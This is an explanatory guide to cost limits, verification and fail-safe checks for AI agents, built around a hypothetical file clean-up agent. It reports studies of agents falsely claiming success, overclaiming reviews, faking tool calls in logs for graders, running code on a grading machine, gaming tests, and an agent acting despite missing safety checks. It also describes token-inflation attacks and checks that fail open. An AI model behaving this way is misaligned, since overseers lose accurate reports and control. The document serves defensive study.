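The counts are rough. A second person who classified the cases independently agreed closely with Khan on their type (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on their causes (0.44).

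The catalogue shows that overruns recur in unrelated projects, but it can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly because they had overruns. A separate check of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related search terms, found similar cases in 12, though only one person classified the cases. The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150. In another case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the feature that summarises the context got stuck in a loop.

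Khan's remedy kept every live test within its cap, including 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness. Those tests used workloads modelled on the catalogue rather than the 63 incidents themselves. The remedy limits the cost of a failure without fixing its cause, so an agent stuck in a retry loop keeps retrying until its budget runs out. By Khan's count, a built-in budget would have directly fixed at most the 12 cases in which the software had no way to set a budget.

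### Attacks that inflate the bill

An outsider who controls a tool can deliberately cause an overrun, because whatever the tool returns may stay in the context and add to the cost of every later call. Zhang and colleagues measured this in 243 runs on six families of models, with ordinary runs for comparison. Among the sessions they could price, the most expensive attack cost $3.40 and the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. Of the 69 priced attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10.

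Their defence checks four things before the harness sends a tool's result back to the model: the size of the prompt, how fast it is growing, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The check on growth usually reacts first. Let p₁ be the size of the first prompt in tokens, and Δp the growth since the previous call. With the middle of their three settings, the harness stops if:

Δp > 10,000, or (Δp ÷ p₁ > 3 and Δp > 2,000)

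The run stops if the prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one step. It also stops after a smaller jump if that jump is more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the size of the first prompt. The 2,000-token minimum prevents needless stops in runs that start with a very short prompt. For example, if the first prompt has 400 tokens, a 1,500-token result is nearly four times as long but harmless.

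This check stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs by mistake. The rate could be much higher for the clean-up agent, whose folder listings may easily exceed 10,000 tokens, so the company should test the thresholds on its own runs first. The check can also miss an attack that adds text slowly, so the other three are needed. The four checks together stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of the three settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, but the checks also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two.

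Fixed limits also stopped legitimate work. A cap of five consecutive steps with tool calls interrupted all 60 test runs of jobs that needed 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers tied that cap to growth in the context, it interrupted none of them.

The harness can also reduce costs by shortening old tool results. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary software to replace them with brief factual summaries. Keeping the full results cost 21% to 36% more than summarising or deleting them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's. Agents whose earlier results were deleted succeeded in only 2 with either model.

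### A budget for each stage

*Bounded Autonomy* gives each stage of a task its own budget. The operator defines the stages in advance, and the agent can't add or change them. For the clean-up, they might be finding the files, archiving them, deleting the originals and notifying the owners. Before unlocking the next stage, software outside the model checks the company's records to confirm that the current one is complete. Each stage receives its budget only once, so the agent can't get more money by retrying, restarting or renaming a stage.

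The ledger accounts for every token in the overall limit:

limit = settled use + outstanding reservations + unspent stage budgets + unassigned tokens + recovery reserve

The recovery reserve is 10% of the limit. An interrupted stage can use it to resume from the last verified progress. The whole run gets at most three such attempts, and nothing refills the reserve. Separate caps limit each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call to two minutes.

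Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 tasks, mostly from the simulated customer-service work in τ²-bench. They compared it with an agent that had the same stages but no stage budgets or recovery reserve. Without an attack, the budgets did little harm. The success rate stayed at 76% with a Qwen model and rose from 83% to 86% with a DeepSeek model, and token use changed by less than 2%. The results under the strongest version of each attack, with the Qwen model, were more mixed:

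| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% to 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 percentage points |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% to 48% |

The budgets saved the most tokens when a single tool result was enormous. They saved only about 5% against false errors, because retries used few extra tokens. In the first attack, they saved tokens but left more tasks unfinished.

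Much of the agents' remaining success came from the recovery reserve. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve and 21% to 31% without it. They used less than 40% of the reserve overall.

This design suits a routine job like the clean-up, where the company knows the stages and can check each one against its records. It would be much harder to apply to an open-ended request such as "find out why our storage costs doubled".

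### Choosing a limit

A company can base a limit on what past successful runs used. If 95 of the last 100 successful clean-ups cost less than $6, a limit of $6 would have interrupted the other five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious an interruption is and whether a person is available to extend the budget.

What a run needs is slightly more than what it spends, because the last call also requires a full reservation. Chen and colleagues calculate the need as the highest value, over all the calls in a run, of:

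spending before the call + reservation for the call

If a clean-up makes ten calls that each cost $0.20 but require a reservation of $0.50, it spends $2.00 but needs a limit of at least $2.30, because the last call must reserve $0.50 after $1.80 has been spent. With a limit of $2.00, the software would refuse the last two calls.

They set each stage's budget from the 95th percentile of this figure across their training tasks, adjust it using tasks held out of the calculation, and add 2%. In the adjustment, they treat a task the agent failed as needing an infinite budget, because otherwise the easy tasks would determine the limit. With their settings, the adjustment requires at least 19 tasks, so a company with only a few past runs can't copy the method and would have to start with a guessed limit and a person watching.

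Another option is to release money as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues gave one group of agents a fixed $0.10, and another group $0.10 that could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 after software verified certain milestones. The first group completed 13 of 24 tasks and the second completed 22. No group had a fixed $0.16, so the extra money alone may explain much of the difference. Milestones also prevent an agent that is making no progress from receiving the extra money, provided the software can tell real progress from apparent progress.

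The limit should also leave enough for an orderly stop. If the clean-up agent runs out of money just after deleting a file, it can't email the owner. Ye and Tan distinguish hard limits, which end the run, from soft limits, which let it wind down. With a hard limit of $10, the company could set a soft limit of $9. Once the agent reached the soft limit, it would start no new files and use the last dollar to finish the current one and send the outstanding emails. The harness can list the finished and unfinished files from its own records without calling a model, which makes it easier to repair anything left incomplete.

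Ordinary work must not be able to use this reserve, and an interruption must not refill it. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could otherwise get more money by causing repeated interruptions.

### What limits cannot do

The clean-up agent could delete the payroll folder with one call that costs less than a cent, well within every limit in the first table. In Agent libOS, having enough budget for an action never counts as permission to take it, and a separate check must also allow it. The company can also limit the damage directly, for example by capping deletions at 500 per run. That would stop the agent from emptying the drive, but the payroll records could still be among the first 500 files deleted.

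A hostile tool can also exploit a limit by using up the budget so that the real work never gets done. In the first *Bounded Autonomy* attack, the work went undone more often when budgets were in place. Automatically restarting the job with another $10 would let the attacker repeat this and would remove the overall limit. When a run reaches its limit, someone should find out why before giving it more money.

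## Who decides whether the task was done?

Suppose the clean-up agent stays within its limits and reports that it archived 412 files, but the archive holds only 380 of them. The report is a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. A crash or a refusal would prompt someone to investigate, but a false success gives the manager no reason to. The owner of one of the 32 missing files may discover the loss months later.

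### How often agents claim success falsely

To measure false success, researchers need a record of the outcome that does not depend on what the agent wrote. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used the customer-service tests in τ²-bench, where software compares the final state of the system with the correct one. In a typical false success, an agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

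Of the 9,876 runs, which came from eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by their closing messages. The agent claimed success in 616 of them. In 753, it admitted that it could not finish, asked whether to proceed, or passed the customer to a person. The rest were unclear.

| Type of customer service | Who can change the system | Failed runs | Failures in which the agent claimed success |
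|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | The agent | 393 of 1,797 | 45% |
| Retail | The agent | 895 of 4,029 | 48% |
| Telecoms | The agent and the simulated customer | 442 of 4,050 | 3% |

Agents falsely claimed success in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations, but only one in 270 telecoms conversations. Telecoms customers can check for themselves whether the fix worked, which may discourage unfounded claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis because the 3% represents only 15 cases, all from one type of work that differs from the other two in other ways.

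Models varied widely in how often they claimed success after failing a task. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked rather than to check whether it had.

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. That figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and from the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Two other designs wrote "success" every time they finished.

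When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they were most likely to claim success on the easiest ones, doing so in 88.2% of failures, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. Agents presumably fail easy tasks less often, but a company that checks only difficult tasks would still miss some false claims of success.

### What agents' own checks miss

Telling the agent to check its work would change little, because agents already do. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* For each run, they identified when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official test on it. They could then compare the agent's own check with the official result.

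| What they measured | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agents that checked their first complete solution | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.43% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.65% |
| Solutions with no reported error that were correct | 51.52% |
| Real errors the agent found and then repaired | 49.36% |

When the agent's check found an error, there almost certainly was one, but when it found none, the solution was correct only about half the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Agents found and fixed roughly three in ten of their wrong first solutions.

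It is still useful for agents to check their own work. The work agents did after their first complete solution raised their success rate by an average of 25.4 percentage points. Training can improve these checks. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over once a weaker one had produced its first complete solution, and demonstrate how to check and repair that solution. After training on these demonstrations, three models' task completion rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. The clean-up agent should check its own work, but the company shouldn't accept a job just because the agent found nothing wrong.

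### Reports of work that never happened

An agent can also report work it never attempted. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service before its release. They recorded which files' contents reached the agent. Every collection could fit in each model's context.

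The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. It claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The combined share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims concealed defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 76.8%, but their users knew that those files still needed review.

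Requiring the agent to use sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews, but it didn't make the agent more honest about incomplete ones. In 83% to 100% of those, depending on the model, the agent still claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness after simpler tasks failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

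Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may cause overclaiming. If a grader cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, both receive the same reward, but the report takes less effort. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model and trained it to admit failure on impossible tasks. Of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% were still misleading.

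False claims are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate group of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

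Many of these agents had done real work and run real checks. One merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository. Another uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but was still running the version from before the fix. The clean-up agent could make the same mistake by citing a successful upload from last week's folder as proof that this week's files are safe.

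### A second opinion or new information

The company could ask another model to judge the agent's work. Advani tested five models as judges, with five prompts, on records of τ²-bench runs. The score was the chance that a judge would find a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the correct result.

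The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. In AppWorld runs, which have no such message, they treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence instead. Their best score was 0.54.

A much simpler program, which Advani trained to recognise word patterns in past runs, did better, scoring 0.83 on new τ²-bench tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The program's score also fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or vice versa. It can help a company choose which runs to inspect, but it can't determine whether a task was done.

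The judges might have failed because they reasoned badly or because they lacked information. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. An agent had six rounds in which to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. Software simulated the visitors and counted the sign-ups on a network that the agent could not reach. After each round, something had to decide whether to keep the agent's change:

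| Who decided | What the decision used | Accepted changes that did not help | Final sign-ups (from 33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | The files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts | 44% | 86.7 |
| Separate software | The number of sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent reported in all 54 rounds that its change was an improvement. When it decided whether to accept its own changes, it accepted every one, and sign-ups fell from an average peak of 95.0 to 76.7 as later changes undid earlier gains.

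The stronger model judged the changes under instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. It accepted half as many changes as the agent had, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. The files it judged from showed that the agent had put a customer's recommendation above the sign-up button, but not whether visitors would respond well to it.

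Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. The judge accepted every change that helped and rejected the rest. A second opinion was enough when the judge could find the answer in the files, but not when the answer depended on how visitors behaved. This contrast matters more than the exact percentages, because the study was a small pilot that used simulated visitors and ran each arrangement three times.

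This also helps explain why a model did well at checking reports in Yang and colleagues' study. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. But the people who labelled the claims relied on the same records as the detector, so the evidence was always available to it. If the clean-up agent's log records a successful upload and the archive later loses the file, a detector that reads only the log will miss the loss.

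Model judges can also fail when they don't see the full record. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested this by hiding part of the record in cases that model judges had decided correctly. The judges gave a wrong answer or no usable answer in about 31% of cases when several steps were combined into one or a sub-agent's work was hidden, and in 20% when earlier history was removed, as happens when a long context is compacted. Restoring the missing records corrected 85.5% of these failures. If the clean-up agent uses sub-agents, a judge should therefore receive the sub-agents' full logs as well as their reports.

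### What makes a verifier independent

A verifier is whatever judges whether a task was done, whether a program, a model or a person. For the clean-up, a short program could do most of the work:

1. Before the agent starts, the program saves a list of every file on the drive, with its owner, its hash and the date someone last opened it.
2. After the agent finishes, the program lists the drive and the archive again, using its own key, which can only read.
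3. It confirms that the archive has an identical copy of every deleted file, that nobody had opened those files for a year and that nothing else on the drive has changed.
4. It asks the mail server which owners received a notice.

This program is independent partly because it reads the state of the system instead of the agent's message. If the archive holds 380 files, the program reports 380, even if the agent claims 412.

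The checking program also has its own information, including a list of the files that were on the drive before the run. It needs this list because a deleted file is no longer on the drive, and the agent's log may not mention it. Without the list, the program could confirm that the archived files were intact but could not detect that 32 others had disappeared.

The agent must not be able to change the program, its saved list or the records that the program reads. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their logs and tried to tamper with the logs. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs. A judge that relied on those logs would have read evidence that the agents had written for a grader to see.

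An agent may also attack the verifier itself. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests in which agents repair broken online services. It reports that in an early version, which left out some of the submission requirements, Claude Opus 5 once ran its own code on the grading machine instead of completing the task. The clean-up verifier should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox, with credentials that the agent cannot use.

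The verifier also has to test for the result the manager wanted, which may differ from the one the agent reported. An agent's report that it archived 412 files could be true even if it chose the wrong files. The misdirected upload would have passed a test of whether the upload succeeded, but failed a test of whether the intended repository contained the changes. For the clean-up, the verifier could restore a few files from the archive and open them to check that the owners could recover their work.

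### Checking that the result lasts

A verifier can read the true state of the system and still be wrong a moment later. Fu and colleagues demonstrated this by changing one of their tasks so that an outside process, which the agent could not reach, restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 runs of the changed task, the agent reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved 6 times. On the original task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs.

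The agent had tested the database before each of the 11 false reports, and each test passed because it ran in the brief gap before the fault returned. Incident-Arena's verifier rejected all 11. It waits until the agent has stopped, then measures the service for three minutes while simulated users keep sending requests.

The verifier also restarts the affected service or triggers the original fault again, and confirms that the agent changed only what the task allowed. In 782 failed runs on the regular tasks, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next time the fault was triggered.

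The agent also often stopped too soon. In 1,638 of the regular runs, it took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the others failed only because the service had not recovered when the agent declared success. For example, a queue of delayed requests might still have been clearing, or the fault might have left duplicate records that the agent needed to remove.

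The clean-up could fail in similar ways. For example, a program that syncs laptops with the shared drive could copy the deleted files back overnight. The company should list the events that could undo the result, such as a synchronisation, a backup or a restart, and run the verifier again after each one. If the archive is supposed to keep files for seven years, the verifier can't wait to see whether it does, so it has to read the retention setting now.

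### How much a check adds

A simple calculation shows how useful a good verifier is. Suppose the clean-up agent completes 70 of every 100 jobs and correctly reports each as done, but also claims success in 60% of the 30 jobs it fails. The manager then receives 88 claims of success, 18 of them false, so a claim is right about 80% of the time.

A verifier that passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones would pass 66.5 true claims and 0.9 false ones, so about 99% of the claims it passes would be true. It would also reject 3.5 completed jobs, which someone would then have to examine along with the 17.1 failures it catches.

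This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(done | claimed and passed) = s × t ÷ (s × t + (1 − s) × c × f)

Here s is the share of jobs the agent completes, c is the share of failed jobs it claims as successes, t is the share of true claims the verifier passes, and f is the share of false claims it passes.

The result depends heavily on f, and the 5% assumes that the verifier is good at catching this agent's mistakes. If the agent checked its work first, the 18 false claims include the errors its own checks missed. A verifier that uses the same information, or reasons in the same way, will probably miss many of the same errors. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only f:

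| False claims the verifier passes | False claims accepted per 100 jobs | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 99% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 95% |
| 60% | 10.8 | 86% |
| 95% | 17.1 | 80% |

In the last row, the verifier passes true and false claims equally often, so its approval provides no information, and the manager would do just as well to believe the agent without it.

Correlated errors also limit the value of adding verifiers. If two verifiers each pass 5% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% will get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 5% will. When Advani combined the word-pattern program with the best model judge, the score rose only from 0.834 to 0.855. A check of the archive and a check of the mail server should complement each other better because they use different evidence.

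An agent's claims of success are also less reliable when the work is harder. If the agent completed only 30 of 100 jobs and still claimed success in 60% of its failures, 42% of its success claims would be true. Among the claims accepted by the original verifier, 93% would be true.

### Flawed tests and missed purposes

A company can't know how many false claims its verifier passes unless it tests the verifier on jobs it knows have failed. Fu and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, in which 7.8% of all proposed fixes were counted as correct but failed the developers' own tests. Before using a task in Incident-Arena, they confirm that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The company could similarly check that its verifier passes a properly finished clean-up but fails an untouched drive and a clean-up in which one archived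 file is empty.

Model judges are harder to test because different models can apply the same instructions very differently. Fu and colleagues asked four models to look for signs of cheating in 2,272 runs. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% of them and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%, but the comparison does not show which was more accurate. Fu and colleagues do not use a model to decide whether a repair passes.

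Some tasks have no final state that a program can check. If the manager asks why storage costs doubled, no database contains the correct explanation. A program can still check parts of the work, such as whether the agent opened every invoice and whether its figures match the accounts. If the company acts on the explanation, it can also see whether costs fall. A person still has to judge whether the explanation makes sense, and will judge it better with both the invoices and the agent's report than with the report alone.

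An agent can also pass a test without serving the test's purpose. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose, so the separate software accepted the change. The model judge rejected a change of this kind because it would add unverified users. The judge had less information about sign-ups, but it was better at recognising problems that the sign-up count didn't measure. The company could face the same problem if it measured the clean-up only by the space freed, because deleting files without archiving them would score just as well. It could use a program to check the archive and ask a model or person to look for unwanted side effects.

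An agent may also reach the correct result in the wrong way. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an earlier version of the customer-service tests involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. Checking the outcome therefore doesn't replace checking each action before it runs.

When agents deliberately game tests, even their basic abilities can be hard to measure. Fu and colleagues cite a study of very long programming tasks in which 10.2% of runs included a way around the verifier. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Smyth and colleagues note that METR finds more cheating on its hardest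 tasks, which determine how high such an estimate can go.

The company would face a similar choice if the clean-up agent met its storage target by archiving files that people had opened last month. Counting the run as a success would overstate what the agent can do, but counting it as an ordinary failure would hide the weakness it had found in the test. The company should record such runs separately and correct the test before using it again.

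## What should happen when a check fails or gives no answer?

The Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of its five safety checks. The other two gave no answer because the logging service had failed.

Microsoft says the agent should have stopped and passed the decision to a person. The company had a policy for approving such actions, but the shutdown took a path the policy didn't intercept. As a result, nothing outside the model reacted to the missing checks.

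### A refusal and a missing answer

Suppose the clean-up agent asks to delete a file, and the harness looks the file up in the register of legal holds. The lookup may show whether the file is on hold. But it may also time out, return an error page or return last week's copy of the register, which leaves the file's current status unknown.

The agent should leave a file alone if the check refuses access to it. If the check gives no answer because of a fault in the register, the right response depends on whether the fault is likely to be temporary, whether the action can wait and whether anyone else knows the answer.

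| What the check returned | Response | In the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| A clear no | Refuse, and don't ask again | The file is on hold, so it stays |
| Nothing, but the fault may be brief | Retry the check a few times | The harness waits ten seconds and looks again |
| Nothing after the retries, and the action can wait | Refuse for now | The file stays until the next run |
| Nothing after the retries, but a person can find out another way | Ask that person | The legal department looks in its case files |
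| Nothing, but part of the job doesn't need the answer | Continue in a reduced mode | The agent keeps copying files but deletes none |
| An answer that is out of date | Treat it as no answer | The harness asks for the current register |

The harness should choose the response, because an agent that wants to finish its task may treat a missing answer as permission.

When a check clearly rejects an action, the rejection has to be final, because some checks may give a different answer on a retry. Suppose a model judges each action and wrongly approves 17% of the bad ones. If its answers were independent, an agent that submitted the same bad action five times would have about a 61% chance (1 − 0.83⁵) of at least one approval. A model's repeated answers are probably related, so the real figure would be lower, but an agent could raise it by rewording the request each time.

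### Failing open and failing closed in code

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks or gives no answer, and fails closed if the action doesn't. This version of the hold check fails open in two places:

```
def may_delete(file):
    try:
        answer = register.lookup(file)
    except Timeout:
        return True
    return answer != "held"
```

The first is easy to find. If the register times out, the function returns True and the agent deletes the file. The second is in the last line, which allows a deletion unless the answer is exactly "held". An empty reply, an error page or the word "HELD" in capitals would allow the deletion.

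A safer version allows the deletion only if it receives one specific answer, and keeps a refusal separate from a fault:

```
def check_hold(file):
    try:
        answer = register.lookup(file, timeout=5)
    except Exception:
        return "no answer"
    if answer == "not held":
        return "allow"
    if answer == "held":
        return "refuse"
    return "no answer"
```

The harness deletes the file only if the result is "allow". If the result is "no answer", it can retry or ask someone. A function that returned only True or False would have no separate value for "no answer", so the harness could not handle that case differently.

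### How often agent programs fail open

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mistake in 40 popular open-source agent systems. They examined all 496 places they found where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Reading the code would show them only which checks existed, so they also needed a standard for which checks should exist.

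Four AI agents produced it. The first described what each model call was for, but not how the code worked. The second received only that description and listed the conditions the program should enforce. The third listed the conditions the code did enforce, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every stage, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgements in total.

The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions, most often because a check covered only some cases. In 130 instances, the program permitted what a condition forbade, and fail-open handling accounted for 57 of these (44%). Including less severe cases, Weng and colleagues found 146 instances of fail-open handling across 30 of the 40 systems.

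The presence of a check was a poor sign that it worked. Code checked both the request and the reply at 82% of call sites, but only 5.3% of sites met all their expected conditions. Many of the checks cleaned up replies and recovered from errors, which keeps a program running but doesn't limit what the model can make it do.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional feature that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The function that runs this check returns "allow" if the reply is empty, the program can't interpret it, or the request fails. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported an error, but the function returns "allow" instead of an error, so they never take effect.

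STORM, a research agent, handles errors better but can misread replies. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer exactly "Yes." or "No." STORM rejects the topic if the request fails or the reply begins with "No". It treats any other reply as approval, including a lowercase "no".

A correct refusal has no effect if the program ignores it. In tests of Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy check refused a dangerous click every time, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the result.

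These findings show that fail-open handling is common, but not that it often leads to harm. Weng and colleagues also examined which gaps an attacker or a model's mistake could exploit. Of the 146 fail-open cases, 23 were in places where a bad reply could cause harm, but correcting the fail-open handling would have limited the attack in only one. However, their screening excluded code that runs only in non-default settings, so it would have missed an optional feature like the one in Gemini CLI. It also focused on harmful replies, so it provides little evidence about checks that never reply.

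The company can test its checks by breaking them on purpose. It could disconnect the register, make the register return an empty page, and delay the register's answer by a minute. The clean-up agent should delete nothing in any of these tests.

### When refusing does more harm

A system that refuses to act whenever a check fails can become unavailable, as Claude Cowork once did whenever its virtual machine failed to start. An agent that repairs outages has a harder problem, because the fault it needs to fix may also have broken its checks. If the Azure agent needed the logs before it could restart anything, it could not restart a failed logging service.

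Delays also cost more in some jobs than in others. Putting off the clean-up for a day means the company pays for a little more storage, while putting off the repair of an online shop for a day loses it a day's sales.

Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload a check stop the work. Someone who floods the register with requests could halt every deletion in the company, even without permission to change any files.

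A simple comparison of expected costs shows when refusal is worthwhile. When a check gives no answer, refusing is cheaper if:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

The agent should refuse when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, H is the harm it would then do, and D is the cost of delaying an action that was right. Suppose one file in 200 is on hold, deleting a held file costs $20,000, and keeping a file for another day costs one cent. The expected harm from deleting a file is $100 and the expected cost of waiting is about one cent, so the agent should refuse. If restarting a frozen test server has the same p, but could do $50 of harm and would cost $500 to delay, the expected harm is 25 cents and the expected cost of waiting is $497.50, so the agent should go ahead.

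The weak point in this calculation is p. An attacker may have disabled the check to get a harmful action through, so the action may be much more likely to be wrong than usual. A safer rule is to let an action proceed without an answer only if its worst outcome would be acceptable.

### A short list of safe actions

A company can make a system fail closed for ordinary work and still allow a few actions in an emergency. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots directed by a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies which robot may act, on which objects, where and until when. Software outside the model then compares every proposed action with the mission, and a separate check covers physical safety.

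If the signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's recorded state is out of date or the checking software hits an error, the robot can't continue its mission. But refusing every action could be dangerous, for example if the robot's arm is pressing against someone. The design includes a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the robot may use them. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the robot must never carry out the model's unchecked instructions, even if the checking software has crashed.

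Even an action that looks safe needs conditions. In an early test, the operator's policy should have let the robot return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery. The researchers had left out that condition, so the software accepted an unjustified return. Once they added it, the software refused the same action. Without such conditions, an attacker could fake emergencies to keep a robot from ever finishing its work.

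The evidence for the emergency actions is thin. In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the checking software refused all of them. But the software was working in those trials, so they don't show what would happen if it failed. The design also does nothing to stop an attacker from flooding the software with requests.

For the clean-up agent, the safe actions could be to start no new deletions, save a list of finished and unfinished files, and send the manager a fixed message. These actions don't require the register and can't destroy a file. The Azure agent could similarly keep collecting evidence and alert an engineer without changing anything.

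### Asking a person

The system can fall back on asking a person, but this works poorly if it does so all the time. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks, as people who saw more requests paid less attention to each.

The 93% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 99% of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approved.

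People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code act without asking about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. This may be a better use of their attention, but it depends on their noticing when the agent goes wrong, which becomes harder as its commands get more complicated or several agents run at once.

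One remedy is to ask the user less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut requests by 84%. With that reduction, a user who used to receive 1,000 requests would receive 160 and could spend about six times as long on each.

Another option is to have a model screen the actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, meaning steps that go further than the user wanted. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 actions if 10 were overeager, assuming auto mode also wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. For comparison, it includes a hypothetical worst case in which a user approves 93% of requests without reading them.

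| Who decides | Overeager actions that run (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| A user who approves 93% at random | 9.3 | 69.3 |
| Auto mode | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Auto mode would block about 12 actions, and about two-thirds of those blocks would be correct. If only one action in 1,000 were overeager, it would still block about four harmless actions, and only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. As the agent behaves better, a larger share of the blocks are mistakes, and users may be more tempted to turn the screening off.

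If the screen misses an average of 1.7 of the ten overeager actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. That risk may be acceptable for edits to a draft, but the company shouldn't rely on such a screen to protect files on legal hold. The miss rate could be higher if an attacker designs an action to look harmless.

A person may also fail to answer. If a manager who must approve a deletion has gone home, the system should treat the silence as a refusal. Otherwise, an agent could get the deletion approved by asking when the manager is away.

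When someone is available, the agent has to explain in its request what is missing. If it only asks "Shut down this machine?", the manager may guess, just as the Azure agent did. A better request would list the checks that ran and the ones that didn't, and say that the logging service is down. The manager could then call an engineer who knows whether the machine is in use.

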